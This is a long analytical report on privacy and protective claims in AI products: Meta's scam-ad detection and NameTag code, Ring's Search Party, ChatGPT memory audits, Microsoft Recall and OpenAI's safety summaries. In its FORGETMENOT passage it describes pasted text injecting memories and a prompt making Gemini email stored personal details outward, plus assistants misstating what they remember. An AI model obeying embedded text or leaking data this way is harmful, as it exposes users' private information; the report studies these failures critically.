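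Meta's own tests suggest that verifying advertisers reduces scam ads. After Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory, scam ads there fell immediately by as much as 29%, according to the documents Reuters saw. One analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan had produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over a year, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for ads impersonating someone. But Taiwan had also built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and opened a portal for citizens' reports, so the ministry's figures have the same weakness as Meta's 22%.

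Verification in one country also moved some of the harm elsewhere. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an ad in Taiwan, its algorithms showed that ad more often to users in the remaining countries. Meta's staff concluded that only worldwide verification would prevent this. They estimated it would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion based on the 2024 total. According to the documents, Meta could have introduced verification in any country in less than six weeks, but it chose to accept universal verification only where the law required it.

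Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. The point about other tools has some merit, because a scammer with a stolen identity can pass an identity check, and face matching might still catch the ad. Singapore, one of the few places to require verification, told Reuters that it would broaden its measures, including some that mandate face recognition to counter the impersonation of public figures. But verification also deters scams that involve no celebrity, such as fake shops. The 29% and 22% figures don't show which measure is better, because the first is based on ads and the second on complaints.

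Meta could also have acted more often on suspicions it already had. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the company banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and that some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the documents gave a "selective view". Meta had estimated internally that scams and other banned ads would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, an estimate Stone called too inclusive. Even so, the thresholds suggest that a lack of detection technology was only part of the problem, and a better detector helps less if the company tolerates advertisers it already believes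 are probably scammers.

Meta has since moved towards the narrow version. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. The same announcement describes AI that checks text, images and context for impersonation, including misleading profile descriptions and fake fan sentiment. Because these measures run alongside face matching, it will be even harder to tell how much the matching contributes.

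### NameTag and Meta's smart glasses

While Meta was comparing celebrities' faces with those in ads, it was also building software to recognise people seen through its smart glasses. In June 2026 the technology magazine WIRED reported that Meta had put large parts of this unreleased system, known internally as NameTag, into the Meta AI app that accompanies the glasses. The app was on more than 50 million phones and had contained much of the code since January.

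WIRED worked out the design from the app's code. NameTag would turn each face the glasses captured into a faceprint (a face template) and compare it with a database of faceprints on the user's phone. The app would show a "Person recognized" alert if it found a match, and otherwise would crop the unknown face, index it and store it on the phone for later processing. Meta had never switched the feature on for the public.

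The app processed faces on the device, but this would have done little for bystanders. A stranger on a train has no say in whether someone's glasses compute their faceprint, and the stored crops would have given the phone's owner a collection of faces they had not identified yet. Privacy advocates warned that stalkers and abusers could use such a system to identify strangers in public. Meta declined to tell WIRED how long the app would keep unrecognised faces, whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers, and whether people could opt out.

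Stone at first declined to discuss how NameTag worked, saying that "the feature does not exist". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described WIRED's story as "incredibly misleading". One day after the story, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the code removed. Stone then said that the feature was purely exploratory and that Meta had made no final decision, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). The feature was unreleased and so did not exist for users, but its code was complete enough for WIRED to describe what it would do with a stranger's face.

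Meta, which never launched NameTag, later argued for it as an accessibility feature and did not present it as protection against a harm. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Bosworth said in July that the most common request from blind people was to know who was in the room with them. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to. Bosworth stressed that these users wanted to recognise people they knew, without a central database of faces.

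So NameTag is not an example of safetywashing. But it shows that a company can promise to delete faces after one comparison in its scam detection while developing another product that would store unknown faces for later. Meta's promise covered only the scam feature. Bosworth's argument supports a more limited design than the one WIRED found, because recognising friends does not require keeping pictures of strangers.

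The glasses remain under scrutiny even without NameTag. In October, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey called them "tailor-made for invading the privacy" of wearers and the people around them, and gave Meta until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

### How a lost-dog report starts a search

In October 2025, Ring launched Search Party, which uses people's cameras to look for missing dogs. When someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app, nearby outdoor Ring cameras with the feature turned on use AI to scan their saved footage for a similar-looking dog. If the software finds one, the camera's owner gets an alert with the missing dog's photo and the relevant footage.

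The dog's owner sees nothing unless the camera's owner then decides to share the clip, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The search ends after a few hours unless someone renews it. Ring excludes indoor cameras and lets people withdraw individual outdoor ones.

Ring has already expanded the feature. Tom's Guide's *Ring will help you find a lost dog* reports that Ring opened the searches to people who don't own a Ring camera. Ring's help page, *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, covers the UK as well as the US and describes a second use, detecting signs of wildfire. Detecting fires early could save lives, and it doesn't involve processing anyone's face. It also shows how readily Ring can use the same network to search for something new.

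Search Party is on by default. Consumer Reports points out that Ring scans footage from every available camera in the neighbourhood without asking the owners each time, although it does ask before sharing anything. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder and chief executive, told GeekWire that Ring does not need to balance benefits against privacy because "You give 100% control to your customers." That is a fair description of sharing, but owners can only stop the scanning if they know about the settings, which are separate for pets and fires. Neighbours and passers-by who appear in the footage have no such settings.

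A reasonable argument for the default is that a dog can cross many streets in an afternoon, so a search that covers only a few cameras will probably miss it. Ring could still have asked camera owners when a neighbour first reported a missing dog, which is when owners would best understand the request and be most willing to help. Some would respond too late, so this design would find fewer dogs.

It is hard to estimate how many fewer from what Ring has published. The company says that Search Party has reunited more than one dog a day with its family, but it has not compared that figure with the number of searches, or with the number of dogs that would have come home anyway because of a collar tag, a microchip or a lost-dog post without any camera scanning.

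### From dogs to people

Most people heard of Search Party through an advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2026, which showed cameras activating across a neighbourhood. Viewers called it creepy and asked what would stop Ring from searching for a person the same way. Ring's spokesperson Emma Daniels told The Verge that Search Party was "not capable of processing human biometrics", meaning measurements, such as face templates, that can identify someone. Asked about tracking people, she said the features "are not capable of that today" and that she had no indication Ring was building that capability.

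A few days later, the news site 404 Media published part of an email that Siminoff had sent to all Ring employees soon after the launch. According to the article, *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs*, he wrote that Ring had introduced the feature "first for finding dogs", and that it or similar features would expand to "zero out crime in neighborhoods".

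The two statements can both be true, since Daniels was describing what the software could do in February and Siminoff was describing an ambition. The email makes the word "today" more important, because crime prevention usually means looking for people. But it doesn't prove that Ring planned to search for people by their faces, since a company could try to reduce crime in other ways. Ring's assurance also covers less than it may seem to, because a search for a red coat or a particular car could be used to follow someone around a neighbourhood without involving biometrics.

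Ring already offers face recognition through another feature, Familiar Faces, which lets camera owners register friends and relatives so that the camera can identify them at the door. GeekWire notes that it identifies only people the owner knows. To recognise them, however, the software also has to analyse other visitors' faces, as Facebook's did with bystanders in photos. In June, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reported on a class action that accuses Ring of collecting visitors' face data without their permission. EFF has warned that Ring could eventually combine face recognition with neighbourhood searches. The company would have to decide to do so, but its products already include both capabilities.

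The other concern is police access to footage. Ring's Community Requests tool lets local police ask camera owners for footage during an investigation, and owners may ignore the request. Ring says the tool does not include Search Party footage. In October 2025, the month Search Party launched, Ring announced a partnership with Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read licence plates for thousands of police departments. Civil liberties groups objected that footage might be shared more widely than its owners intended, because some departments connected to Flock had reportedly run searches for US immigration authorities.

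Ring and Flock cancelled their planned integration four days after the Super Bowl. Janjevic (2026), in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*, quotes Ring's explanation that the work would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Ring also said that the integration had never launched and that Flock had received no customer videos. The cancellation removed one way Ring footage could have reached the police, but it did not change Search Party.

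Two weeks later the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to Siminoff, objecting that Search Party was on by default for devices that save recordings to the cloud, and that turning it off took six steps (Krishnamoorthi, 2026). He described the result as a "24/7 surveillance network". That overstates how the feature works, since the cameras would be recording anyway and the AI search starts only after a report. Krishnamoorthi asked for documents about any use or potential use of Search Party to identify individuals, for Ring's rules on police access to footage, for an account of whether Ring trains AI on personal information, and for its contracts with federal agencies. Internal documents about identifying individuals would be better evidence than any public statement of whether Ring intends to limit the feature to dogs and fires.

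By October 2026 Ring had limited its own access to footage. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns* that Ring would encrypt footage by default, though the video would still go to the company's servers for processing before Ring deleted it. The campaign group Fight for the Future, one of Ring's harshest critics, called this "a big security improvement". According to its October page, *Ring = ICE*, camera owners keep the key to their footage and Ring holds a copy for only 24 hours. The group still advised people to turn their cameras off at Halloween, citing Familiar Faces and Ring's continuing partnership with Axon, a police technology company.

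The 24-hour limit is stronger than a statement about what the software can do today because, if the encryption works as described, Ring could not search older recordings later just by writing new software. It could still search the past day's recordings, which is long enough to find a person as well as a dog.

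## Assistant memory and the claim that the user controls it

Ring's chief executive said that the company's customers had complete control. OpenAI made a similar promise when it began testing memory for ChatGPT on 13 February 2024. The launch post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), states, "You're in control of ChatGPT's memory."

OpenAI said memory would save people from repeating themselves. The protective claim was its promise that users would be in control, since it did not present memory itself as protection from a harm. Turning memory off gives users part of the control they were promised, because ChatGPT then no longer personalises its answers using earlier conversations. It is harder to say how much control they have while memory is on.

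### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory in three stages, starting with saved memories, which are short notes about the user. According to Willison's blog post *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI added a tool called "bio" to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. When the model sends a sentence to this tool, ChatGPT stores it and shows it to the model again in later conversations. The model itself does not change. Users could view the saved notes in their settings and delete any of them.

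In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats. This gave it far more material but made its memory harder to inspect, because what it picks up from old conversations may not have fixed wording or a place in a list, as a saved memory does. Paying subscribers got the full version first, and free users got a lighter one in June.

The third stage came in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines many conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user. An early version had supplemented saved memories since April 2025, but OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work without them. The new version can also revise its memories over time. If someone mentions a trip to Singapore in July, ChatGPT should later remember that the trip is over and stop recommending restaurants there. OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth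 of its previous level, which made it practical to offer them dreaming.

Each stage expanded the assistant's capabilities. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can now also use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, so it can draw on emails that other people wrote.

OpenAI judged the new memory system by whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences, and keeps up with changes. It reported improvements on all three. These are sensible measures of usefulness, but they don't measure whether people can find out what ChatGPT remembers or delete it.

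### What a user can control

"Control" here covers at least four abilities: deciding what ChatGPT remembers, and seeing, correcting and deleting those memories. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes at least one option for each, though the options vary by account.

| Control over | What OpenAI offers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Asking ChatGPT to remember something; turning Memory off; temporary chats, which create no memories | While Memory is on, ChatGPT also chooses what to remember |
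| Viewing | A memory summary; sources listed under some answers; asking ChatGPT what it remembers | The summary can omit details, and the sources may not include everything that shaped an answer |
| Correction | Editing the summary or a saved memory; telling ChatGPT that something is wrong | The chat, file or email that the information came from stays as it was |
| Deletion | Deleting memories, chats and files; disconnecting apps | Each copy needs its own deletion, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days |

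The summary and the sources make it easier for users to see what ChatGPT remembers. As Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains, the sources let people see what ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, and edit or delete it. This is more useful than a long list of memories because it connects a remembered fact to the answer it affected.

Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a divorce has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps. One of the quicker options, "Don't mention this again", only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Turning Memory off doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it back on. OpenAI also exempts some safety uses of context from these controls, and they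 continue in rare, high-risk situations even when Memory is off.

Temporary chat has become a weaker control since the launch. In 2024 a temporary chat did not use memory. Now it can draw on existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting, and the user cannot change this choice once the conversation begins.

OpenAI is more cautious with some customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise workspaces for regulated industries, the improved memory is off until an administrator makes it available. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter protected health information when using the feature, because its contract for handling such data does not cover it. OpenAI has legal reasons for these restrictions, and hospitals have duties that ordinary users do not, but the restrictions still show that OpenAI can run the product with memory off by default and that it considers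 the feature a poor fit for health information.

### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI disclosed from the first day that ChatGPT would save some things without being asked. The 2024 post told users they could ask it to remember something "or let it pick up details itself", and Fortune (2024) reported the same. Later descriptions were less clear. In April 2025 OpenAI described saved memories as those "you've asked it to remember". In 2026 it wrote that saved memories had relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. Someone reading only these later accounts would expect most saved memories to begin with a request.

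Two research teams have used donated conversations to check the claim that users control an assistant's memory. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had used their GDPR right to obtain a copy of their data. They analysed the data of 80 of these users, looking for each message in which ChatGPT's memory tool, called bio, confirmed an update and tracing it back to what the user had just written. They found 2,050 saved memories, from 65 of the 80 users.

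Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message that contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. Just 25 people had made any such request.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, obtained almost the same result from a larger and very different group. They studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whose conversations a related project had collected in February 2026. Of these users, 766 had saved memories, with 7,051 updates in total. Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for spelling mistakes and mixed languages, and classed 4.64% of the updates as responses to a user's command.

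The main weakness of both figures is that the teams identified requests by matching phrases. A person who writes "from now on, use British spelling" wants ChatGPT to remember it, but the message might contain none of the phrases on the list. Matching can also count messages that aren't requests, because people say "save" and "note that" for many reasons. Zaman and Hoque checked 200 messages by hand to decide how close a match had to be, which should have removed some of these errors. The true share of requested updates could approach half only if the researchers had missed a huge number of requests, so the finding that ChatGPT starts most updates is probably right, though the exact percentage is less certain.

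Memories "started by the system" may also be welcome, or partly under the user's control. A user who mentions being vegetarian may be pleased when ChatGPT remembers it. Neither team asked people whether they wanted the memories they had. Since September 2024, OpenAI has shown a "Memory updated" notice that lets users review or remove what ChatGPT has just saved. Someone who sees the notice and leaves the memory alone has exercised a little control. But the donated files do not record whether the notice appeared, and it did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT.

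Zaman and Hoque argue that OpenAI's documents presented memory as something the user directs, and that their data contradict this. Their claim is too strong, because OpenAI also stated on its help page at the time that ChatGPT might save details "without you needing to ask". The two audits do show that the control OpenAI promised included little control over which memories were created. In practice, users could mostly review and remove memories that ChatGPT had already saved.

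### What the saved memories contained

How a memory is created matters more when the subject is sensitive. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering things like health details unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the memories by content. By its classification, 28% of them contained personal data, and 7% contained data in categories the GDPR specially protects, such as health and religion. Among the people with memories, 54% had at least one in a protected category, and 35% had at least one about their health.

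These figures are approximate. When the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on only 74% of the decisions about personal data. The law's definition of personal data is also so broad that almost any note tied to an account could fall under it. The 28% is better understood as the share of memories whose text contains an obvious personal detail, most often a name or something about the person's work or social background.

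GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories, and here the researchers agreed with it 93% of the time. Their categories came from studies of how people understand each other's minds. One memory recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. Most were milder, because the researchers counted any preference, wish or goal as a "desire", and desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Wanting to practise self-control falls under the same heading as fearing failure. A list of a person's goals is still useful to anyone trying to persuade them.

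GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased what the user had written, and another 14% followed logically from it. The other 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that the researchers did not show to the model. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn a question about a friend's illness into a note about the user's health. Such mistakes are the best argument for letting people read and correct individual entries.

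Zaman and Hoque looked specifically at health, and some of their conclusions go further than their data support. Their classifier marked 41% of the memories as health disclosures, and 62% of those were included because they gave an age, gender or occupation. The same classifier gave 82% of all memories its lowest risk score, which is meant for text with no personal health data, so the 41% and 82% figures cannot both be right.

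They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest disclosures, but by their own scoring, 3.63% of memories were high or extreme risk, almost the same as the 3.62% of whole conversations. Conditions that carry a stigma, such as addiction or HIV, made up about 8% of health disclosures in conversations and under 5% in memories. The share for symptoms fell from 16% to 4%. ChatGPT seems to have been filtering out some sensitive material, as OpenAI said it should, though a conversation and a one-line memory are hard to compare. Memory still contained 256 high-risk entries. A memory also stays in use long after the conversation that produced it, so a sensitive detail can do more harm there even if it is no more common.

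Dash and colleagues tried giving people control earlier. Their prototype, Attribution Shield, predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a rewording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In their small test of 36 messages, around nine in ten rewordings still got a useful answer. The tool would help less when the personal details are the reason for asking, as they often are with medical questions.

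### How much of the memory users can see and delete

The two audits could count only the memories that ChatGPT listed. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether assistants remember more than they show, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers invented two people, gave each about 83 personal details, and worked these into ordinary tasks on each service. Many details were deliberately unusual so that an assistant could not easily guess them. The researchers then deleted the chats, left the longer-term memory in place, and compared the details each assistant displayed with those it could still give when asked.

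Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the results for details the invented people mentioned without asking the assistant to remember them.

| Assistant | Details shown in visible memory | Details given when asked about each one | Answers revealing a detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0% |
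| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |

On average, the visible memory fell about 21 percentage points short of what the assistants could recall. Gemini and Copilot showed none of what they recalled when asked directly. Claude showed everything it recalled, so an assistant can have a memory without this gap.

OpenAI suggests asking the assistant what it remembers, but the answers were incomplete. ChatGPT listed 26 of the 83 details in reply to a general question, but gave 59 when the researchers asked about them one at a time. Copilot replied that it did not have a user's date of birth, then gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt. To find out what an assistant remembers, a user might have to ask about each fact separately, which requires already suspecting that it is there.

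The deletion tests cannot show that any company kept the data permanently, because they were run after only two days. OpenAI warns that deletion takes time to spread through its systems, and when a user turns off the use of chat history, it allows itself up to 30 days to remove what ChatGPT learned from past chats. This delay may also explain some of the gap in visible memory, because the researchers had just deleted the chats. The tests ran through June and July, around the time OpenAI was bringing dreaming to free accounts, so ChatGPT may have been changing during the study.

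The result is still a problem for the user. ChatGPT mentioned an invented person's ulcerative colitis and work visa approval two days after every visible trace of them was gone. It could hardly have guessed these details, as it might guess someone's gender. A person who clears the memory before lending a laptop to a relative needs the deletion to work immediately.

Jarin and colleagues found another weakness in users' control over what assistants remember. They pasted in text, such as an email, that contained words like "remember this", and asked for help with it. The share of details that Copilot stored rose from about 40% to 65%. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from ordinary conversation, but it stored half of those in the pasted text. The assistants were apparently treating words in a document as instructions from the user. Anyone who can get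 a user to paste in text they wrote might therefore be able to add to the assistant's memory of that user.

Remembered details can also leave the service. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself in these tests. Under prompts designed to cause a leak, it put 59 of the 83 details into messages to an outside recipient at least once, including a home address and a health condition. The tests do not show how often such leaks happen in normal use.

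### Asking a memory system to forget

FORGETMENOT used the deletion controls that the companies provide. Many people would instead tell the assistant to forget something, as OpenAI's launch post encouraged them to do ("just tell it"). *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Mozilla and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, tested requests of this kind. It tested the software that developers use to give AI agents a memory, not ChatGPT or any other commercial chatbot.

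The team compared six set-ups that used the same language model. One had no memory, and another kept the most recent text in view. Three were published systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2), and the sixth was MilaMem, the team's own prototype.

To test deletion and correction, the researchers gave each system a chain of related facts and asked questions to check that it knew them. They then asked it to change one fact and forget another, and repeated the questions. A request counted as a success only if the system had known the fact beforehand, so it got no credit for forgetting something it had never retained. MilaMem carried out 47% of the deletions, Letta 19%, and the others none.

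The systems did even worse on corrections, and none succeeded with more than 3.7% of them. The test was demanding because the agent had to update everything that depended on the changed fact and stop mentioning the old version. For instance, if a user moves from Paris to Rome, the agent should also stop suggesting dentists in Paris. People would reasonably expect this of a correction, but it requires the system to track which memories depend on which.

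Some of the zeros are due more to the test set-up than to the products. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the software that connected it to the benchmark did not use that function. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if it receives the exact text. MilaMem, which scored 47%, hides a forgotten memory from searches but keeps the original in a log. Hiding may be enough to stop an agent from bringing up a divorce, but it would not protect the information if someone stole the log.

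The systems did better at reporting what was in memory. When asked about a topic, the five systems with a memory scored between 66% and 84% for complete and accurate reports. An agent could therefore describe a memory fairly well and still be unable to remove it.

Control over the creation of memories produced the most encouraging result. Goel and colleagues added a filter to MilaMem that checked each new fact against a rule set by the user, such as "Do not retain the user's health information." The filter reduced the share of prohibited facts that the system could recall from essentially all to at most 15.6%, but it also discarded about 15.5% of the facts that the user had allowed. Many people would accept that loss to protect health information, since an assistant that forgets a harmless preference is only a nuisance. A rule like this narrows what the assistant remembers and spares people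 from finding and deleting sensitive entries later.

### Why a feeling of control can increase disclosure

Controls affect how people behave as well as what a system stores. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) reports three experiments on whether people reveal more when they feel in control of their information. In one, the researchers invited students to fill in a profile for a campus networking site. Some students learned that the researchers would publish every profile, and others that they would publish a random half. The second group revealed less, even though their risk of exposure was smaller, seemingly because they could no longer decide whether their answers appeared.

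In another of the experiments, participants could give or withhold permission for the researchers to publish their answers. Those with more explicit control revealed more sensitive information to a wider audience. Brandimarte and her colleagues attribute this to people concentrating on the moment of release, which they control, and giving too little thought to what others may do with the information later. If the extra disclosure is large enough, a control meant to protect people can leave them more exposed than before.

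A control can be reassuring even if it doesn't work. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people a social media feed with settings for choosing what it showed. Some of the settings worked and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They often blamed themselves when the results were not what they expected.

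Both experiments came before AI assistants had memories, and neither measured what people tell a chatbot, but they suggest a risk that OpenAI could test. If the words "You're in control" lead people to tell ChatGPT more about their health or their marriage, the controls have to be good enough to make up for the extra disclosure. Gaps that users cannot see, such as an incomplete summary or a slow deletion, are the most worrying because users still feel in control.

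### Microsoft Recall and the case for visible memory

Microsoft had to rebuild the controls for Recall, its memory feature for Windows, before it could release it. When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it said the feature would take a screenshot every few seconds so that people could search for anything they had seen on their screen. Microsoft stressed that the screenshots stayed on the computer and that users could pause Recall, exclude apps and delete screenshots. It planned to have Recall on by default.

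Security researchers soon found that the preview version stored the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database, which malicious software on the same computer could copy. On-device processing kept the information from Microsoft, but it also gathered months of a person's private activity in one place, where it was easier to steal. Microsoft's advertised controls did not address this problem.

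In June Microsoft made Recall opt-in and required people to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, its face, fingerprint or PIN sign-in, before viewing the pictures. It then postponed the launch. By the general release in April 2025, it had also encrypted the database, added a filter for information such as passwords and card numbers, and let users remove Recall entirely. These changes reduced the risk itself, whereas the original controls had mostly let users delete material after Recall had recorded it.

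They did less for bystanders, because if one person in a private chat uses Recall, it can capture the other person's messages too. The messaging service Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. This protected people at both ends of a conversation but caused some difficulty for users who wanted screenshots or relied on accessibility tools.

There is still a good case for memory that people can see. Chat services stored conversations before they had memories, and few users could tell what a company had learned from those logs. A list of saved memories shows users some of what the system has inferred about them and lets them object to it. It also helps outside researchers. Dash and colleagues, like Zaman and Hoque, could count how many entries users had started themselves only because ChatGPT kept separate entries and included them in the data users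 could download.

By September 2026, according to Zaman and Hoque, OpenAI had replaced the list with the summary as the default, and the downloadable data no longer seemed to include individual memories. OpenAI's complaint about the list is fair, because old notes go out of date and maintaining them is tedious. But the lists were short enough to manage. People with saved memories had about 32 each in the first audit and nine in the second. Users can still switch back to the list where that option is available. OpenAI could keep the summary as the default and add a full, dated record of what dreaming has inferred to the download, so that users and researchers could check the summary against it.

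## Records of past chats kept to detect danger

Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the assistant from using earlier chats to personalise its answers, but not from using them to look for danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes this second use and introduces "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. The post presents the notes purely as protection against suicide, self-harm and violence towards other people, but they also expand ChatGPT's capabilities, now letting it carry an inference about someone's state of mind or intentions from one conversation into another.

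### How a safety summary works

The process starts when a conversation contains signs, even subtle ones, of suicidal thinking, self-harm or an intention to hurt somebody. OpenAI says it reserves the notes for rare, high-risk situations, but it has not published the threshold.

A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning then writes a short factual note. OpenAI keeps it for "a limited time", which could mean days or months. If a later chat raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT takes it into account. It may then try to calm the person, refuse to give dangerous details, or suggest something safer. In all other chats the note should have no effect.

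Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context matters, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. These choices largely determine how intrusive the system is, and OpenAI has not published any of them.

### Why one conversation may not be enough

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they want to hurt a former partner, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks how to find someone's address. Many people ask that for harmless reasons, and nothing in Thursday's chat sets this person apart. The narrow version of the system, which checks each conversation separately, would miss the danger however good its detector was, because the evidence is in Monday's chat.

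This is a better argument for keeping records than most companies have for expanding what their AI can do. But it applies only to danger spread over several chats, and OpenAI was also trying to fix a problem within single chats. OpenAI had admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then respond less safely many messages later. OpenAI can address that by training the model to give more weight to what the person has already written, without keeping anything for the next chat.

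### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI tested both kinds of problem with simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The figures for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

| Test | Improvement, suicide and self-harm | Improvement, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

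Only the second row is good evidence for safety summaries, because in a single conversation the earlier warning signs are usually still in the model's context without a summary.

OpenAI does not give ChatGPT's safe-response rates from before the improvement. A 52% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% of cases to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate was at most 66%, or at most 48% if OpenAI means percentage points. So ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these harm-to-others tests, which were difficult by design. That was a good reason to change something, but ChatGPT could now be failing one case in ten or seven in ten. OpenAI had disclosed more the previous October, when its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave baseline evaluations for sensitive conversations.

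A model can also do better on dangerous cases just by becoming more cautious with everyone. OpenAI checked for this by comparing everyday chats with and without the summaries, and found that users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the harder cases are harmless conversations that look dangerous, such as those of a crime novelist, a nurse asking about overdoses, or someone whose crisis has passed. These are too rare to affect an average over everyday chats much, and OpenAI gives no separate results for them.

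OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean that two-thirds of the summaries lost one point for a small imprecision. If the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest score. The second case would be much worse for users, since a bad summary might record someone's fear of a violent relative as a threat made by that user. OpenAI does not say which case is closer to the truth, or whether people or a model gave the scores.

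### False alarms when danger is rare

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for real users either, and when danger is rare, even a low rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be dangerous.

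The table compares this example with two variations, again for 100,000 conversations and a detector that catches 90% of the dangerous ones.

| Dangerous conversations | False-alarm rate | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

Catching more of the dangerous conversations would barely reduce the share of false alarms. A detector that caught all 100 in the first example would still be wrong about 91% of the conversations it flagged. The assumed detection rate of 90% may also be too high. In October, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and ChatGPT's separate system for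 alerting parents sent no alerts.

Keeping notes makes the false-alarm rate more important, because one mistake can affect later chats. If each safe conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, someone who has 30 of them has a 26% chance of at least one false flag, and someone who has 100 has a 63% chance. In practice, the mistakes would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as the novelist and the nurse. Either way, the missing retention period matters because the longer OpenAI keeps the notes, the more people have a mistaken one on file at any given time.

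In OpenAI's design, ChatGPT uses a note only when a later chat also raises a serious concern, which serves as a second check. The two checks would often make related mistakes, since a novelist who writes about a murder in one chat may well still be writing about it in a later one. A second check that also had a 1% false-alarm rate would cut the 999 wrong flags to about ten only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first.

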